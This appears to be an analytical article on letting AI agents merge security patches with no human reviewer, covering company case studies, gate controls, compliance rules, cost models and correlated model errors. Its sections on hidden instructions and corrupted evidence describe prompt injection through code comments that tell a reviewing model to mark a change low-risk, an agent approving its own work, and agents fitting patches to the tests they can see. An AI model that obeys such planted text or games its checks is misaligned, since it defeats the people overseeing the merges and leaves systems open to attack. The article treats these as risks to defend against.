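TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain data to help investigators fight crime, has published one of the fuller accounts of a security agent that finishes some work without a person. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026) describes an agent that triages security alerts, reviews infrastructure changes, answers helpdesk questions and writes dependency patches. All the figures are the company's own.

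In 30 days, the agent closed about 238 security alerts without involving anyone, or 17% of those it received. It passed the rest to engineers with the background it had gathered. It may also approve four kinds of infrastructure change:

- new read-only permissions outside the live system
- one-line additions to the list of outside addresses that a system may contact
- switching on additional cloud services
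- changes that only reformat a configuration file

The agent never merges code. It opens pull requests for its dependency patches, and a person merges each one. Jessurun and Franklin call automatic merging of the narrowest repeated patterns "the obvious next step" and plan it for the second half of 2026.

The account doesn't give the share of those 238 alerts that the agent closed wrongly. The total would include any real attacks the agent closed as false alarms, so it measures how much work the agent saved but not how safe it was. TRM Labs could estimate the error rate by having engineers re-examine a random sample. If 60 closures all proved correct, the rate would probably be below 5%.

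Other companies do let agents merge changes, or approve them for merging, without a human reviewer. At Intercom, a customer-service software company, an agent approves over 19% of pull requests across the two main codebases, according to *AI is approving our pull requests*. The company first ran a pilot of more than 100 changes, and engineers reverted none of them. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, an agent wrote, approved and shipped 497 changes. The agent doesn't approve large changes, so engineers have a reason to submit small ones, which are easier to reverse.

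Atlassian takes the more cautious approach that most vendors document. Its agent opens pull requests for vulnerability fixes, and engineers decide whether to merge them. Another program closes the ticket only after confirming that the fix is live.

| Company | Work the agent finishes without a reviewer | Reported results | Work that needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | Closing some alerts, approving four kinds of change | 238 alerts closed in 30 days | Merging any code |
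| Vercel | Approving low-risk changes in one large repository | 671 merged, none reverted | Security, login, payments and infrastructure changes |
| Intercom | Approving small changes | 497 written and shipped in four weeks | Large changes |
| ZenBusiness | Merging minor dependency updates | About 250 merged and over 800 handed back in seven weeks | Major updates, weakly tested code |
| Atlassian | None of the merging | Over 55 fixes merged in three months | Every merge |

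Vercel's policy explicitly excludes the patches that concern a security team most. Intercom's system is broader, and its engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. But agents take part in over 93% of the company's pull requests, so the human-written changes may well be unusually difficult.

ZenBusiness comes closest to the dependency example, and its agent hands back more than three updates for each one it merges. Before merging, the agent judges whether the tests would catch a bad update. One service had hundreds of passing tests, but none covered the modules that used the database, which the update affected. A reviewer who saw the passing tests could easily have approved the update. A team that wants more automatic merges may therefore have to spend its first months writing tests.

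### Controls around the gate

An agent that can change the gate could approve its own work. The team should keep the gate's code, its list of classes and its limits in a repository that the agent cannot write to, and should require two people for any change to them. The agent may add a test with its patch, but any patch that alters or deletes an existing test should go to a reviewer and the code owner.

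#### Credentials

The patching agent, the test machine and the gate need different permissions. The agent needs to write to its own branch (a separate copy of the code) and open a pull request. The test machine needs to read that branch and run it in isolation. The gate needs to merge code but not write it. Czarniak recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the repository and branch under review, so that an attacker who takes over the agent cannot reach the company's other code.

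ZenBusiness' agent never holds its credential. A separate service adds the credential to each permitted request, and the agent has no tool for writing code. The credential still permits writing code, so a mistake in that service could give the agent more power than the company intended. A credential with narrower permissions would protect against this.

At TRM Labs, the agent approves changes through an ordinary user account, and its approval can satisfy rules that require a code owner's consent. This is convenient when a change only reformats a file, but the same platform also writes patches. A team that copies this setup should use separate accounts for writing and approving, and should leave both off the list of code owners for important systems.

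#### Hidden instructions

An attacker could put instructions in the code a model reads, such as a library comment telling it to label the change low-risk, and can hide them from people with invisible characters. Vercel strips those characters, never automatically approves changes from unknown authors, and gives the classifying model no tools. The model can return only "high" or "low", so an attacker who fools it gains one unreviewed merge and no other access. But with a security patch, one merge could be enough to open a back door, which is another reason to set the impact level with ordinary code.

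The gate's decision should apply to one exact version of a patch. Otherwise, an agent or attacker could add a line after the checks have passed. TRM Labs ties each verdict to the version its agent reviewed, and any new change triggers another review.

#### Limits and the stop switch

A daily cap on merges limits the damage if the agent suddenly starts making the same mistake everywhere. In the worked example, a bad dependency update costs $5,450 on average, so with a cap of 20 merges, a night of only bad updates would cost about $109,000. The team can set the cap by dividing the largest loss it would accept by the average loss from one bad patch. This is only approximate, since 20 services that fail together may cost more than 20 that fail on different days.

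Anyone on call should be able to use the stop switch without proving something is wrong. At ZenBusiness, a label on a pull request keeps the agent away from it until someone removes the label. The team also needs a switch for the whole gate and should test it regularly.

#### The log

Czarniak lists three things to record for every AI-written fix: the model version that proposed it, the test results that supported it and the engineer who approved the merge. When no engineer has approved the individual patch, the log should name the person who approved that class of patch. The log should also include the patch's exact version, the version of the gate's rules, and the estimates of p and impact the gate used. With these records, a team that later discovers a flaw in a model or test can find every patch that depended on it.

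ZenBusiness attaches the agent's full verdict to each pull request, with a link to the session that produced it. Engineers can reopen the session and question the agent, but the company keeps sessions for only about a month. An incomplete security patch may go unnoticed for much longer, so the permanent log needs to include the evidence itself.

### What PCI DSS and SOC 2 require of approval

The current version of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment-card data, has separate requirements for code review and change approval (PCI Security Standards Council, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, 2024).

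Under Requirement 6.2.3, a company must review its own software for vulnerabilities before release, and the requirement's notes allow manual review, automated review or both. If the company uses manual review, 6.2.3.1 requires a knowledgeable reviewer other than the author, and management must approve the result. The standard therefore doesn't require a person to read every line.

The approval requirement is less clear. Under requirement 6.5.1, every change to a live system needs a documented reason, a record of the security impact, testing, a way back to a secure state, and approval by "authorized parties". The accompanying guidance says that "individuals" with suitable authority and knowledge should approve changes. Requirement 6.5.4 separates the roles for test and live systems so that a company deploys only reviewed and approved changes.

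A manager could approve a patch class in advance by signing a document that states the approval's limits and expiry date. The gate would record that document as the approval for each merge. This seems compatible with the wording "authorized parties", but an assessor could reasonably read the guidance as calling for a person to consider each change. The team should ask its assessor before it opens a class on any system the standard covers.

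SOC 2 is an audit of how a company protects its systems and data. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes, but doesn't mention human code review. *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), from the US accountants' professional body, AICPA, says that applying the criteria takes judgement and offers "points of focus" to help. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, advises that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. If a model writes a patch and then approves it under another account, an auditor may doubt that the two roles are separate.

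Phamous and colleagues argue that compliance frameworks require a consistent process for managing changes, not manual peer review. The wording of CC8.1 supports this. Intercom consulted its auditors, Schellman, before expanding its system, and designed its records to contain the same evidence whether a person or an agent approved the change. Neither company publishes an auditor's opinion, so their accounts are encouraging but don't show what another auditor would accept.

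### When attackers are already using the flaw

If criminals begin to exploit the payments login flaw and the daily chance of a successful attack rises to 5%, each day of exposure costs $250,000, or about $10,400 an hour. In the table, we assume that a temporary block costs $5,000 and cuts the risk to a tenth. An on-call reviewer costs $2,000, takes two hours and catches 60% of bad patches, the same share as an ordinary reviewer.

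| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review after two days | $781,000 |
| Merge immediately without review | $700,000 |
| Block immediately, ordinary review after two days | $336,000 |
| On-call review, then merge after two hours | $303,000 |
| Block immediately, on-call review, then merge after two hours | $289,000 |
| Merge immediately, on-call review finished two hours later | $287,000 |

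About $280,000 of the loss in each case with a review comes from bad patches that the reviewer misses. Having someone competent review the patch soon matters most, and doing so just before or just after the merge makes little difference to the total loss.

Merging first has the lowest estimated cost, but its $2,000 advantage over a block with on-call review is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The calculation also assumes that the only harm from a bad patch is that the original flaw stays open for two hours. If the patch could lock out every customer or create a second vulnerability, the block is the better choice.

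The advantage of merging first grows if the team cannot block the attack and must wait a long time for a reviewer. With a 12-hour wait, merging first saves about $99,000 compared with reviewing first. A sensible emergency procedure therefore starts with trying to block the attack and calling the on-call reviewer. It allows merging first only if the team cannot block the attack, the reviewer is hours away, the patch has passed its checks and the team can reverse it quickly.

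The on-call manager, not the agent, should declare the emergency. SOC 2's points of focus include a process for urgent changes, and according to Cloudaware's *CC8.1-13 Provides for Changes Necessary in Emergency Situations*, that process still covers authorisation, testing and approval. To meet PCI DSS on a payments system, the manager should also record an approval before the merge, even if nobody has read the code yet.

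The review after the merge needs a deadline and a named reviewer. If the deadline passes without a review, the gate should alert someone else instead of reverting the patch, since a revert would reopen the flaw. The reviewer should also check whether anyone broke in before the merge, because the patch won't remove an intruder.

### How long to wait for a dependency update

Delay usually favours attackers, but a new version of a library can itself be malicious. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to send web requests. The attacker published two malicious versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Each installed a second package that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2026), a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog. npm removed the packages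 after about three hours.

Three hours was long enough to cause damage. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports that the security company found signs of the malicious versions at several customers, mostly on developers' computers and in Docker containers (packaged environments for running software). The extra package was the only change to Axios, so a team's ordinary tests would probably have passed. The malicious code also ran during installation, before those tests would have started. An agent that installs each new version to test it can therefore infect the test machine, even if the gate later refuses the update.

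The waiting period must therefore begin before any machine installs the package. npm can refuse versions younger than a chosen number of days, and Dependabot has a similar "cooldown" setting. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious Axios versions.

In the dependency example, the open vulnerability costs $100 a day (a 0.05% chance of a $200,000 loss). Suppose a poisoned release would cost $2 million, and somebody would always discover it during the wait. Waiting one day is worthwhile if more than one release in 20,000 is poisoned. If the only alternative to installing at once were a week-long wait, the threshold would be about one in 2,900. Extending the wait from one day to seven costs another $600 and helps only against poisoned releases that go undetected for more than a day.

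For a routine update that fixes no known vulnerability, waiting does almost no harm, so a week is reasonable. For an update that fixes one, a day may be a better default. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, a person should decide whether to shorten the wait, after checking that the release came from the maintainers and looking for unexpected new packages. The protection depends on other people examining the release during the wait, so it is weaker for libraries that few researchers watch.

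The team can sometimes avoid the choice by picking an older version that already contains the fix. TRM Labs' agent generally chooses the latest release in the same minor series. But if version 4.2.1 fixed the flaw 12 days ago and version 4.2.3 came out this morning, the gate can merge 4.2.1 now and 4.2.3 after its waiting period.

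## Where the thresholds fail

The merge gate lets the agent merge a class of patches without human review when the upper bound on the class's error probability, p, falls below the break-even. Either number can be wrong without the records showing it. The checks may miss the same errors, the loss estimates may be poor, the next patches may differ from the audited ones, or someone may be trying to manipulate the gate.

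### Checks that fail together

Suppose a gate runs three checks, and each misses 10% of bad patches. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same bad patch 0.1% of the time. But if 4% of bad patches rest on a wrong premise that every check misses, such as the belief that file names reach the report server already decoded, then at least 4% of bad patches get past all three. Each check still misses only 10% when the team tests it alone.

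If 39% of patches fail, as in the Northwestern study, and the checks never reject a good patch, p would be about 0.06% with independent checks and 2.5% with the shared premise. The limit for the login fix behind a temporary block is about 0.5%, so the agent could merge the fix if the checks were independent, but not with the shared premise. A fourth check that accepts the same premise would barely change p, while a much weaker check that catches half of those 4% would roughly halve it.

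Programs written by different AI agents share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote their own version of a missile-interception program, this time running 48 agent-written versions on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many versions drew a circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so overlapping checks are worth having, but multiplying their miss rates exaggerates their value.

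In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among three programs on 224 contest-style problems. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, or 27% when one model wrote all three. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, where many security flaws occur.

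The overlap also affects models that review code. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, then asked each model whether its own conversions preserved the original behaviour. In the category designed to provoke subtle errors, 262 conversions had changed the behaviour, and the models approved 83 of them (32%). Approval rates for these errors ranged from 0% for several models to 100% for one. Models sometimes explained correctly how division differs between the two versions, then concluded that the behaviour had not changed. In a similar test, *Broken by Default* (2026) found that models missed 21% of 89 proven vulnerabilities in code they had written.

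Adding a second model may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, a different company's model, raised the share to 57%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Song excluded one set of records because its origin was uncertain.

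Review by a different model can also make code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, let reviewing models rewrite programs but not run them. Claude Opus 4.7's revisions raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that were correct from 72% to 90%, while GPT-5.5's revisions lowered the share for Opus's programs from 91% to 83%. A merge gate can avoid this problem by letting the reviewing model reject a patch but not edit it.

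Better models may not remove the overlap in their errors. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found on one set of tests that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

Giving one agent the role of reviewer doesn't make it independent either. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 170 results that passed functional checks but were vulnerable, in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems. Nearly half lacked a needed security control, which is easy to overlook when reading only the changed lines. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, so it is unsurprising that they made similar mistakes. That model is small and fairly old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents.

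A team can test whether its checks miss the same flaws by running all of them on a set of known bad patches and counting the patches that pass every check. If the joint miss rate is 4%, about eight patches in a set of 200 would get through. If none of the 200 gets through, the 95% upper bound on that rate is still 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 patches, again with none getting through.

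The most useful extra check relies on something the models did not write, such as the owner's list of who may read which reports. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites evidence that tests written by a model reproduce that model's errors, and proposes using a specification as an outside standard. But a specification written by people can still be ambiguous. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some versions failed because the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which gave different answers near the limit. If a rule is ambiguous, every check based on it may rest on the same misreading.

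### Inputs that are guesses

In the payments case, reviewing the login fix costs $100,800 and prevents an expected loss of $420,180. The second figure depends heavily on guesses that the detection probability, d, is 30% and that the loss, L, is $5 million if nobody notices a bad patch in time. The table shows the loss that review would prevent under other plausible guesses.

| Loss if unnoticed, L | d = 10% | d = 30% | d = 60% |
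|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $108,060 | $84,180 | $48,360 |
| $2 million | $216,060 | $168,180 | $96,360 |
| $5 million | $540,060 | $420,180 | $240,360 |
| $20 million | $2,160,060 | $1,680,180 | $960,360 |

Three of the twelve results are below $100,800 and favour merging immediately. If L is $5 million, the decision changes only when d exceeds about 83%. If d is 30%, it changes when L is below about $1.2 million.

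The table holds B, the loss from an attack during the wait, at $5 million. But if a bad patch leaves the hole open, L and B are losses from much the same attack, and a team that has overestimated one has probably overestimated the other. If both are really $1 million, review prevents $84,180 in losses and costs $20,800, so the team should still review the fix. Changing one input at a time can therefore make a decision look more sensitive to errors than it is.

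When the decision remains uncertain, the team should compare the costs of the two mistakes. An unnecessary review wastes $52,440 in the mildest case in the table, while skipping the review costs an expected $2,059,260 in the worst. If only those two cases were possible, the team would have to be about 97.5% sure of the mild one before merging without review.

#### Rare, large losses

A short record without failures does little to rule out rare ones. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' main experiment had passed the same 200 random tests, yet 21 failed at least once in the next million. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1%. A program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

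Suppose one merge in a class could cost $5 million, and the team wants to show that the expected loss per merge is below the $800 it pays a reviewer. The team would need about 18,750 clean merges to show that the chance of that loss is below the required 0.016%. After 300 clean merges, the upper bound on that chance is still 1%, so the expected loss could be as high as $50,000 per merge.

Past losses can also give a misleading average. If 99 in 100 bad patches cost $10,000 each and the other costs $5 million, the average is $59,900. A team that has recorded 20 bad patches has an 82% chance of having seen no large loss, so it would probably estimate the average at $10,000.

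A team can instead ask the system's owner to describe the worst realistic failure, and have a person review every patch that could cause it, as the gate requires for severe-impact patches. It can also reduce the possible loss by limiting which data the code can reach. Both remedies depend on someone knowing what the system does. If nobody realises that an internal tool can issue refunds, the gate will treat the tool as low impact until someone exploits it.

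### Records that go out of date

An audit record describes a particular agent working on particular code with a particular mix of flaws. Changing any of these can change p, even if the change looks like an improvement.

Prompt wording alone can affect a model's reliability. When Reddy and colleagues gave their models three versions of the same instruction, the share of conversions that changed behaviour ranged from about 19% to 32%. The share was highest with the most detailed version, which mentioned other programs that relied on the code. The paper's other figures imply an overall rate of about 20%, so the range may be overstated. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can also make reviewing models criticise correct code more often.

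*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), the Northwestern study, shows how much a result can depend on the codebase. The build and test instructions that helped so much in C and C++ helped far less in Go and Rust, where projects are built more uniformly. Agents also stopped more exploits when the exploits were provided as readable source code instead of binary files. A new scanner that reports flaws in a different format could therefore change p even if the agent stayed the same.

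The mix of flaws can shift gradually. Suppose 90% of the fixes in a class are simple, with a 1% error probability, and the rest are harder, with a 20% error probability. The average is 2.9%, below the login fix's limit of 4.8%. Once the agent has cleared most of the simple flaws, the harder ones might make up 40% of the class, and the average would rise to 8.6%.

The table suggests which changes should reset the record.

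| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Reset every class that uses it |
| New prompt, tool or source of information for the agent | Reset the classes it affects |
| New checking model, test suite or scanner | Rerun stored good and bad patches, including ones the old checks rejected; reset if more bad ones pass |
| New framework, programming language or permission system | Reset the classes that touch that code |
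| Different mix of flaws | Split the class and count each part separately |
| Ordinary code changes | Keep the record, but drop audits older than about six months |

A team may not know when its agent has changed. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Marcelo Oliveira says GitHub chooses models by weighing cost against capability and documents its choice. When asked whether customers have a say, he does not mention a way for them to choose. A team using such a service should check the documentation regularly and watch for a sudden change in the share of patches that fail its checks.

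Frequent resets could keep a class closed permanently. Even at 20 audits a month, the team would need just over three months to collect the 61 clean audits required for the login fix, which is too long if the supplier replaces the model every two months. The team could give results from the old model some weight, but there is no established rule for how much, and Reddy and colleagues found that neither price nor general capability predicted which models made fewer errors. The practical alternative is to keep one version for longer and accept its known weaknesses.

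### Small changes that add up

Two patches that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a gateway in front of the report server rejects file names containing `../`, and the server repeats the check. The server's check is so slow that attackers can use it to overload the server, so one agent removes that check and relies on the gateway's. Another agent removes the gateway's check because it rejects some legitimate names, and relies on the server's. Each patch passes its tests on the version of the code its agent started from. The patches change different files, so merging them produces no conflict warning, but once both are merged, neither check remains.

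The number of possible interactions between patches grows faster than the number of patches. Five merges a day form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190, so a team that goes from five to 20 has 19 times as many pairs that could interact. If a hypothetical one pair in 10,000 interacted harmfully, five merges a day would have about a 22% chance of causing at least one such failure in 250 working days, and 20 a day would have about a 99% chance.

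A merge queue helps by adding waiting changes one at a time and rerunning the checks on the combined code. In this example, it would stop the second patch if a test requested the payroll file through both the gateway and the server. If the tests cover each part only on its own, the combined version could still pass.

A large change can also arrive in pieces, each below the gate's limit. An agent changing how an internal service stores its settings might open thirty pull requests that each edit one file. Developers often divide work like this because small changes are easier to understand and reverse, so the gate shouldn't flag it as suspicious. But the whole redesign might be merged without anyone considering whether it is sound.

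The gate can count unreviewed merges and changed lines for each component and trigger a review after, say, 20 merges or 500 lines. The reviewer should compare the current code with the last version a person reviewed, instead of reading each patch separately.

Models may not be reliable at this task. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models reviewing several rounds of changes lose track of unresolved defects and report ones developers have already fixed. Czarniak adds that models often misjudge complex vulnerabilities when a large codebase must be split into chunks. A person who knows the system would do better, but the combined change may be long and hard to review. Changes spread over a year could also stay below any limit that resets each month.

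### Corrupted evidence

An audit record measures how often ordinary patches are bad. An attacker looks for the unusual patch that the gate will wrongly accept, so even a class with 300 clean audits could be vulnerable.

Hostile inputs can lead agents to write vulnerable patches that pass functional tests (Peng and colleagues, 2025, and Chen and colleagues, 2025, both cited in Cai, Liu and colleagues, *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, 2026). *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, but concedes that no defence fully protects a reviewing agent from instructions planted in code.

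Evidence can also mislead when no attacker is involved. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that agents' patches for operating-system kernels sometimes stop a crash without fixing its cause. Cai and colleagues warn that a new test written by a model can pass that model's own incorrect patch. Le and colleagues found that newer models had improved more at stopping exploits than at passing the developers' tests.

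Czarniak advises treating the whole codebase as untrusted input. The same caution should apply to bug reports, so a patch based on a stranger's report should go to a human reviewer even if the agent may normally merge that class of patch. The team can also withhold some tests from the patching agent and change them regularly. If the agent's patches keep passing the visible tests but start to fail the withheld ones more often, the agent is probably fitting its patches to the tests it can see.

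Neither precaution is complete. An agent has to read a bug report to fix the bug, so the team cannot remove everything an attacker might have written from its input. Withheld tests become less useful each time someone studies why the agent's patches failed them and uses the findings to improve the agent. Training can make the problem worse. Le and colleagues point out that a model trained on patches that passed weak checks learns to write more patches like them.

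### Who answers for an unreviewed merge

When an unreviewed patch causes a breach, several people may have contributed to the decision to merge it without feeling responsible. The developer didn't read the patch, the security team only switched on the feature, and the supplier only suggested the code. Organisations often discover this problem only after an incident, when nobody knows who should investigate, tell customers or decide whether to stop merging that class of fix without review.

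When asked about a patch that closes one vulnerability and opens another, Oliveira said that GitHub is responsible for the quality of its suggestions and that customers decide what to merge. GitHub's position does not specify who inside the customer's company is responsible for the merge, or what GitHub would owe a customer for a bad suggestion.

The opposing view is that a named person must answer for every merge. Czarniak would have an engineer review every pull request an agent opens and tie every agent's account to a human controller. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* proposes a narrower rule, under which changes to authorization, identity, payments or policy need a reviewer who can explain them without relying on a tool's output. The argument for these requirements is that people examine a change more carefully when they may have to defend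 it, and that someone who understands the code can respond faster when it fails.

An engineer's signature on a patch doesn't guarantee that they reviewed it carefully or understood it. An engineer who has 90 seconds for each of 2,000 pull requests can sign them all while being able to explain very few. Blaming that engineer for a bad patch would also draw attention away from the manager who set the pace.

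When a class of fixes merges without review, one workable arrangement is to make the person who approved the class responsible for the decision to automate it, the system's owner responsible for the impact estimate, and the team that runs the gate responsible for applying the approved rule. Each should be able to close the class, since it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they cannot stop. These roles need successors, because a class may stay open long after the person who approved it has left. The arrangement still doesn't ensure that anyone understood a particular patch before it merged. If a system needs that assurance, the team should keep reviewing its patches.

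### Whether people should review every patch

The best argument for universal review is that it doesn't depend on the gate's estimates. If the gate misclassifies a permission change as a minor update, or the estimate of L is ten times too low, a person still sees the patch before it merges. Reviewers may also know things the tests don't cover, such as which customer depends on an odd feature.

The decision rule leaves out some benefits of review. Xiang and colleagues note that review spreads knowledge and helps engineers coordinate. Engineers who have stopped reading changes may struggle to repair the system in an emergency. Waiting for a reviewer also often does little harm, since most of the flaws in CISA's trial could wait for the next system update.

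Oliveira reports that an earlier version of Autofix, which only suggested fixes, helped customers clear their security backlogs four times as fast as people working alone. This is the supplier's own figure, but it suggests that a team can work much faster and still require human approval.

Human reviewers are not fully independent of one another either. In the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated, people working separately also made many of the same mistakes. Human reviewers' errors may still differ from a model's, and that is the difference that matters when they review its patches.

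The best argument against universal review is that engineers may not be able to keep up with it. Suppose agents produce 100 fixes a week and engineers can properly review 60. After ten weeks, 400 fixes will be waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven weeks. For the dependency update in the worked example, that delay would cost about $4,700, while the review would prevent an expected loss of $65. Reviewing urgent fixes first would protect the most exposed systems, but less urgent fixes might never be reviewed.

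Engineers can keep up with required reviews by reading less carefully. SRLabs cites a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, where only 48% of developers said they always checked AI-assisted code before adding it to a project. A rule that requires human approval can therefore look strict in the records while few people read the code closely. Its supporters may also relax other checks because they believe a person has reviewed the code.

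*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that agents should replace human inspection. To reduce missed defects, it recommends that several independent agents agree before a change merges. The evidence on shared errors makes this a weak basis for merging high-impact patches. Requiring agreement helps when at least one agent notices the fault, but not when they all accept the same wrong premise. In Song's experiment, even the mixed pair of models missed 43% of the planted errors.

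A team can also reduce the number of patches before it cuts back on reviews. Oliveira advises companies to remove false and duplicate findings first, then prioritize flaws that attackers can reach and that affect important systems, so that a backlog of alerts doesn't become a backlog of pull requests. In the example, removing 40 of the 100 weekly fixes this way would let engineers review the rest properly. But if those 40 include fixes for real, reachable vulnerabilities, the team will have left those vulnerabilities unrepaired.

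Human review of every patch is the better default for a team that can read each one carefully and still merge it promptly. The team can test whether it can do this by measuring how long patches wait and by planting bad patches during busy weeks. If reviewers miss most of the planted patches, or urgent fixes wait for weeks, the rule no longer provides the protection that justified it. The team then needs fewer patches, more reviewers, or a narrow class of patches that can merge without human review.
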